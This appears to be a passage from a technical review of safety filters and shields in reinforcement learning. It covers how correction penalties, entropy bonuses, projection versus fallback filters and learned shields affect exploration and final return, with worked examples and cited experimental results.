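| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, putting the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three tasks, and several runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other arrangement, but training took 3 to 12 times as long because it required differentiating through each projection. The last column somewhat overstates performance because it reports the best of eight settings for each task, and returns varied a lot between runs.

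A2C gives the clearest evidence that an algorithm can miss an optimum the filter allows. On the pendulum, its return was −177.1 without a penalty, and the filter intervened about 170 times per episode. Adding a penalty to the policy's loss raised the return to −7.1. The filter and the task were the same in both cases, so learning accounts for nearly all of the 170-point difference in return.

Penalties don't always help. On the point-robot task, A2C's return was −19.5 without a penalty and −50.2 with a penalty of weight 1 in the reward, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode. The best safe path in that task runs close to the obstacles, and Markgraf and colleagues found it hard to balance the penalty against the task. TD3's return on the pendulum also fell to −45.5 at the largest weight.

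### What a correction penalty does to the optimum

An agent behind a perfect filter can always propose the action the filter would have executed, which earns the same reward and avoids any penalty for being corrected. So if the policy can take any form, a correction penalty of any weight doesn't lower the best achievable return.

The penalty helps because it changes the return of policies that rely on corrections. In the example that stalled at u = 2, the return was flat, and a penalty of w(u − 1)² gives it a slope of −2w there. The policy then moves back to u = 1, and from there the reward's own slope moves it to 0.5.

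The argument breaks down if the policy can't make the safe proposals it needs. Suppose a very simple policy has to propose the same number u in two states that occur equally often. In one state, every action up to 2 is safe and the reward is −(u − 2)². In the other, the limit is 1 and the best executed action is also 1. Proposing 2 everywhere is ideal, because the filter turns it into 1 exactly where that is needed. A penalty discourages this solution. With weight w, the best compromise is

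u = (2 + w)/(1 + w)

which is 1.5 for w = 1 and costs 0.25 of reward in the first state. As w grows, the loss approaches 1. Without the penalty, the filter did part of the policy's work, and a limited policy can need that help.

A neural network or a policy with a fixed amount of random noise may be limited in the same way. Even if the noisy policy is centered on the best safe action, its noise will trigger corrections near the boundary, so a large penalty can move the center further inside the safe region.

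### An entropy bonus counts proposals

Many algorithms, including the SAC algorithm that Oh and colleagues used, maximise the return plus a temperature τ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The entropy term can speed up learning considerably. Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it makes the shortfall of softmax policy gradient shrink exponentially. But the method then approaches the best policy for the combined objective, and that policy can depend heavily on action aliasing when there is a filter.

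Suppose there are ten possible proposals in a single state. One is the best safe action and earns 1. The other nine all lead to a fallback action that earns 0.9. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each proposal a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). With τ = 0.1, the best action's probability is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 9e⁹) = e/(e + 9) ≈ 23%

The agent can earn an entropy bonus of up to 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22 by spreading its choices over nine proposals that all lead to the same fallback. This outweighs the 0.1 of reward it gives up, and its average reward is 0.923. If the bonus counted the two executed actions once each, the agent would take the higher-reward action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, and its average reward would be 0.973.

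A correction penalty reduces this effect. If one of the nine proposals is the fallback action, which needs no correction, and the other eight each incur a penalty of 0.2, the best action's probability rises to 57%. With a very large penalty, those eight proposals have almost no probability, and the best action's probability rises to 73%.

The agent can also drop the randomness after training. The best action has a probability of 23% and each of the others 8.5%, so an agent that always takes its most probable action picks the right one here. This is less reliable over many steps, because the agent learned its values while it was still acting at random. Lowering the temperature is more direct. At τ = 0.01, the best action's probability is 99.96%. However, a lower temperature also reduces the incentive to explore, which matters most early in training, when the agent doesn't yet know which of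 the ten proposals is the good one.

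## How filtering changes exploration near the boundary

An agent explores by adding randomness to its proposals, so that it sometimes tries actions whose value it hasn't yet learned. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter may replace different proposals with the same action, which is called action aliasing, so the agent may keep collecting the same result.

All three of the cart's actions are safe in 20 of its 35 safe states. Two are safe in 8 states, and only braking is safe in the other 7. In those 7 states, which include x = 4, v = 3, the agent records only what braking does.

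This helps the cart find the best safe run, which takes seven actions: accelerate three times, brake twice, hold, and brake again. Without a filter, an agent that picks actions at random completes this run on average once in 3⁷ = 2,187 attempts. Behind the projection filter, it does so twice in 81 attempts, which is 54 times as often, because the filter brakes at three points on the run whatever the agent proposes, and at another point it changes a proposal to accelerate into holding, the correct action. With the braking fallback, the agent completes the run once in 81 attempts.

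### Samples that pile up on the boundary

Suppose an action is a single number that must not exceed a limit, and the agent draws its proposals from a normal distribution. A projection filter replaces every proposal above the limit with the limit. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the executed actions divided by that of the proposals.

| Mean of the proposals | Share of executed actions exactly on the limit | Remaining spread |
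|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation inside | 16% | 0.87 |
| On the limit | 50% | 0.58 |
| One standard deviation outside | 84% | 0.26 |
| Two standard deviations outside | 98% | 0.08 |

When the agent's mean is one standard deviation outside the limit, only 16 in every 100 proposals are safe, with or without the filter. Without the filter, the other 84 actions would be unsafe but all different. The filter replaces them all with the same safe action, so the agent loses the evidence that might have pushed its mean back towards the limit. This is how pile-ups produce the flat value estimates that can stall policy gradient methods.

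With several inputs, projection onto a flat boundary removes variation in only one direction. In the two-motor example, the second thrust still varies, so the agent can learn how to set it. A filter that redraws until it gets a safe proposal doesn't produce repeated copies of a boundary action. It needs two draws per action on average when the mean is on the limit, and about six when the mean is one standard deviation outside it.

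### When restricted exploration still finds the optimum

A perfect filter blocks only unsafe actions, so the agent misses only data about actions that no safe policy uses. As long as the agent keeps proposing every action with some probability, it will eventually try every safe action in every safe state it can reach.

Filtering can also hurt exploration. A conservative filter can block a useful safe action, which may cause a loss that no amount of exploration can make up. The filter may also allow the action but steer the agent away from the states where it is useful, so the agent rarely tries it. If the filter learns from the agent's data, it may block a safe action only because the agent hasn't tried it, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct the filter.

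In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) asks when an agent with restricted exploration can still learn the optimal values of the unrestricted problem. A rule that always blocks some action in some state prevents this, because Q-learning has to keep trying every action. Chen considers rules that depend on the path taken, so an action may be blocked after one sequence of moves but available after another.

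For finite problems with a known environment and no randomness, Chen proves that such a rule preserves the optimum exactly when it meets a coverage condition. The condition is that, for every non-goal state s and every action a, some permitted sequence of actions leads to s and allows a as the next action.

Chen illustrates this with an agent that must cross a four-by-four grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. If the rule forbids two moves right in a row, the condition holds. An agent that has just moved right into the second square of the top row can't move right again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. If the rule instead allows a move right only immediately after a move down, the condition fails, because no move down ends in the top row and so the agent can never try moving right there.

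The condition is stricter than necessary for finding a good route. Under the second rule, the agent can still go down, right, down, right, down, right, which is one of the shortest paths. The four moves it never tries keep their initial values. If those values are too high, the learned policy may prefer the untested moves.

Chen's result suits restrictions that apply only during learning, such as the example of a robot whose faulty motor may fail if the robot turns right twice in a row. It doesn't help with filters that enforce an absolute ban. An unsafe action is unsafe however the agent reached the state, so the filter has to block it every time. For a safety filter, the corresponding condition covers only safe actions, and a perfect filter meets it in every state the agent can reach.

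### Faster learning behind a shield

Unsafe actions often end an episode early, so an unfiltered agent may spend most of its training near the start. Carr, Junges and colleagues measured this effect in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, using six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and earns most of its reward at the end. Their shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Building it requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

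In one task, the agent has to get through a maze of traps. An agent that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps. With the shield, it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average. It therefore sees the reward from the start of training, and REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, learned the task much faster with the shield. The shield also sped up learning for several of the other four algorithms, though two variants of deep Q-learning still struggled to converge.

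On a task where the agent has to get past a faster robot, the shield hardly helped. Random actions rarely reached the goal either way, succeeding in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield seldom intervened, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good action available.

Some of the speed-up comes from information about the task rather than from safety. The shields also block moves into dead ends, from which the agent could never reach its goal. Carr and colleagues describe a choice between three regions: a dead end, a dangerous region and a region that always leads to the goal. A random agent picks the region that leads to the goal a third of the time, while a shielded agent can pick only that one. A filter that only prevented failures would still let the agent enter the dead end.

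Other studies report faster learning, as Oh and colleagues did on the Circle task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a drifting vehicle learned faster and earned more reward on average with a filter. Early in training, the filter made large corrections, and episodes still ended prematurely because the vehicle strayed too far from its path. Later the agent needed fewer corrections and the episodes grew longer.

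In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded a forklift at the crossings nearest the exit, where collisions are most likely. With eight shielded crossings, the average score over 300 training episodes was 420, compared with −186 without a shield, and the share of successful episodes rose from 16% to 71%. But each collision subtracts 500 points, so a shield would raise the training score even if the agent learned nothing. We can't tell from these averages how much of the gain came from faster learning.

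An agent that explores less because of a filter can still perform well. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents that choose both a control input and how long to wait before the next one. With a filter, the agent stayed in a small region with high rewards. Without the filter, it visited a much wider region, earned less reward per step and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode.

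### Evidence of harm

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for harm from filtering in a larger experiment. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, using PPO or SAC, with ten runs for each combination of settings. They compared fallback filters with projection filters based on barrier conditions.

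In the docking tasks, PPO agents behind projection filters began to dock successfully earlier in training, but agents behind fallback filters reached a high return with less data. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. A fallback filter does not intervene until the last moment, so the agent collects more varied data, while a projection filter restricts the agent more and leads to more duplicate data.

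This fits the pile-up calculation, but the comparison doesn't isolate duplicates as the cause. A barrier condition can also limit how fast the system approaches the boundary, so the projection filters may have blocked more safe actions. The results also depended on how the filter found its safe set. Among filters that found it by simulating a backup controller, a projection filter led to no improvement in three-dimensional docking, and a fallback filter did badly in two dimensions.

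Overall, the most reliable method was to train without a filter and penalise violations. Filtering with a penalty for each intervention came second, though with PPO it often did better than the unfiltered method. Hamilton and colleagues ranked the methods by the agents' performance with the filter switched off. That is the right test for an engineer who wants to remove the filter, but it can't show whether filtering lowers the best return an agent can reach with the filter on.

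They also give a reason to be careful with studies that favour safe learning methods. They tried to replicate some of these studies and found that the comparisons had made the problem easier for the safe agents, for example by giving only them easier starting states. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this.

### Switching the filter off after training

An engineer may want to remove a filter because it is too conservative or too slow to run, but the agent may rely on the filter's corrections. If the filter instead removed unsafe actions from the agent's options, the policy was not directly trained on them, and its behaviour once they become available depends partly on chance.

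Carr and colleagues tested two ways of removing the shield. They trained agents with it for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or faded it out by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives averages for REINFORCE over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
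|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes ended in a violation. Fading the shield out let the agent learn from a few mistakes while the shield still prevented most. Rewards for agents with a fading shield stayed close to those for agents that kept it, because the agents with a fading shield had already found the way to the goal. A temporary shield can therefore speed up learning even if it is too strict to keep, but five violations are still too many if the designers accept none.

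Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence on the filter varied between tasks and between training runs. In two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained behind a fallback filter succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention changed these rates to 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the same penalty succeeded in 89% of tests with the filter and 92% without it. On the pendulum task, the agents always succeeded with or without the filter.

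*CBF-RL* (2025) reports a similar pattern for simulated navigation around obstacles. Agents trained with only a filter learned quickly but did much worse without it. Agents that were also rewarded for safe behaviour could reach the goal without the filter, much as a correction penalty removed dependence on the filter in *Safety Filtering While Training*.

### Filters that learn from the agent's data

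So far the filter has stayed the same while the agent learned. If the filter depends on data, exploration also determines what the filter will allow later. When it blocks an action for lack of evidence, the agent can't gather that evidence by trying the action, so the filter may block it forever.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a related problem with learned safety critics. Suppose a robot has to move a bag without spilling its contents, and the critic is trained only on data from a policy designed to stay safe. That policy may never pick up the bag, so the critic learns how safe the cautious actions are. In use, however, it has to evaluate task actions, such as dragging the bag across the table, that almost never appeared in its training data.

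Tappler, Pranger and colleagues avoid the deadlock by treating unknown actions as safe during training. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), they start with a shield that allows everything. After every 1,000 episodes, they fit a small model to all the data so far and build a new shield from it. The model describes only what matters for safety, such as the type of ground and whether there is a pit next to the agent. After training, the final shield treats every unknown action as unsafe.

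The shield therefore starts out loose and becomes stricter as it learns where the dangers are, so agents regularly fall into pits early in training. Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 grids with slippery ground, with 30 runs on each. In a medium-sized grid with pits on alternating sides, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest grids of this type, unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.

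There was hardly any difference in the three smallest grids of this type, or in grids where the pits were farther from the best path. Even in that medium-sized grid, shielded agents took longer to get from their first successes to reaching the goal consistently, about 3,000 episodes compared with about 1,000 for unshielded agents.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare robust (cautious) shields with optimistic ones. Their method takes the possible transitions as given and estimates their probabilities while the agent trains. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

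The robust shield treats an action that the agent has barely tried the same way as one that is known to be risky. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of robust shields by supplying the same number of samples for every action, but an agent that collects its own data behind the shield is not given these samples.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield with probability 0.05 and pick any action at random. In two of their five tasks, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes, and in some of the others the restriction made no significant difference to reward. Because the agent sometimes takes dangerous actions by design, this method can't enforce an absolute ban on them during training.

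Caution didn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route and collected a lot of data on it. The robust shield then rated that route safer than the alternatives, only because there was less data on them, and kept the agent on it.

The timing of updates also mattered. The table gives the final reward and the probability of an unsafe episode for three tasks, averaged over 100 runs. In the predator task, an ant must get around a predator without slipping towards it. In the gravity task, the agent earns more by visiting checkpoints closer to a gravity well. In the sinkhole task, several goals with different rewards lie among holes.

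| Episodes between updates | Predator | Gravity | Sinkholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74, 9.7% | −2.32, 0.0% | 78.71, 5.4% |
| 500 | −10.46, 11.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 84.78, 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.27, 4.5% | 8.27, 3.9% | 57.05, 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 6.06, 4.0% | 12.92, 8.2% | 57.93, 3.6% |

Before the shield's first update, every action looks unsafe, so the shield falls back on allowing any action that is nearly as safe as the safest one. Updating the shield frequently gave poor rewards on the first two tasks, probably because the first update came when the agent had seen only a few routes, and the new shield then favoured those. On the sinkhole task, frequent updates gave the highest rewards, so no single update schedule was best on every task.

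### Widening a safe region without any failures

Some methods expand the safe region from the inside and never take an action that might fail. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, trace several of these methods to work with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict an unknown function and give an error range for each prediction. The range is wider where there are fewer data nearby. The agent starts in a small region known to be safe. As it collects data there, the error ranges just outside the region shrink, and the region can expand to include places that are safe even in the worst case.

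This works only if the system behaves similarly in nearby states. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can't grow beyond what the current model allows unless data from inside the region also reduce the uncertainty outside it. They therefore assume a limit L on how quickly the system's behaviour can change as the state or action changes.

An example shows why the agent has to explore at the edge. Suppose a robot moves along a line and stops every half metre to measure its safety margin, which must not fall below zero. The true margin is 2 at the start and falls by 0.4 per metre, so the robot is safe up to 5 metres. The engineer doesn't know this and assumes only that the margin can't change by more than L = 2 per metre.

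The measurement at the start guarantees safety for 2/2 = 1 metre. More measurements at the same spot would not extend this distance. But if the robot goes to the 1-metre mark, it measures a margin of 1.6, which guarantees another 0.8 metres, so it can move on to 1.5. It continues until it reaches 3 metres, where the margin is 0.8. That guarantees only 0.4 metres more, so the robot can't safely go to the next stop. An agent whose reward kept it near the start wouldn't get this far.

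With L = 1, the robot gets to 4 metres. With the true value, L = 0.4, the first measurement is enough to certify all 5 metres as safe. If the goal is at 4 metres, choosing L = 2 therefore makes it permanently unreachable, however thoroughly the robot explores.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest region that is safe under the current model and removing from the model every transition that the data or the limit L rules out. They call the point where neither the region nor the model can improve further an equilibrium, and they prove the region never shrinks. On classic control tasks, the algorithm reached equilibrium within a few rounds and without any violations. But they note that the final region may be smaller than the true maximal one, and that the agent will probably not reach a safe region that is cut off from the one where it started. The method also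 assumes a system without randomness and an initial model that is certain to include the true behaviour.

### Separating slow exploration from a lower optimum

When an agent behind a filter earns less than expected, longer training doesn't always show whether the filter or the learning caused the shortfall. A slow learner will eventually catch up, but an agent that has stopped exploring may stay at the same return forever, just as it would if the filter had lowered the best return it could reach.

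A better test varies the filter used during exploration separately from the filter the final policy must use. Q-learning allows this because it can learn from data that a different policy collected. An engineer can collect data behind the most permissive filter known to be safe and learn a policy for the conservative filter by taking the maximum only over actions the conservative filter can output.

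Take the robot that can reach its goal through a gap in 3 steps or by a detour of 7. Suppose an agent trains behind a filter that blocks the gap and ends up with a clumsy route of 9 steps. The full experiment might give these returns:

| Filter during data collection | Filter that the final policy uses | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | 0.430 |
| Permissive | Conservative | 0.531 |
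| Permissive | Permissive | 0.810 |

The difference of 0.101 between the first two rows is due to poor exploration, and the difference of 0.279 between the last two is due to the blocked gap. A fair comparison requires the same algorithm and the same amount of data for all three agents, with many runs of each. The data must also cover the detour well, because an agent that collects data behind the permissive filter may soon use only the gap.

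The gravity task of Brorholt and colleagues shows why the middle row matters. With a shield built from the true probabilities, the agent earned an average reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, it earned only 8.27, and about 4% were unsafe. The adaptive shield may have blocked the better routes to the end, or it may have started allowing them only after the agent had stopped exploring. To find out which, one could freeze each final adaptive shield and train a new policy for it on data collected behind the shield with the true probabilities.
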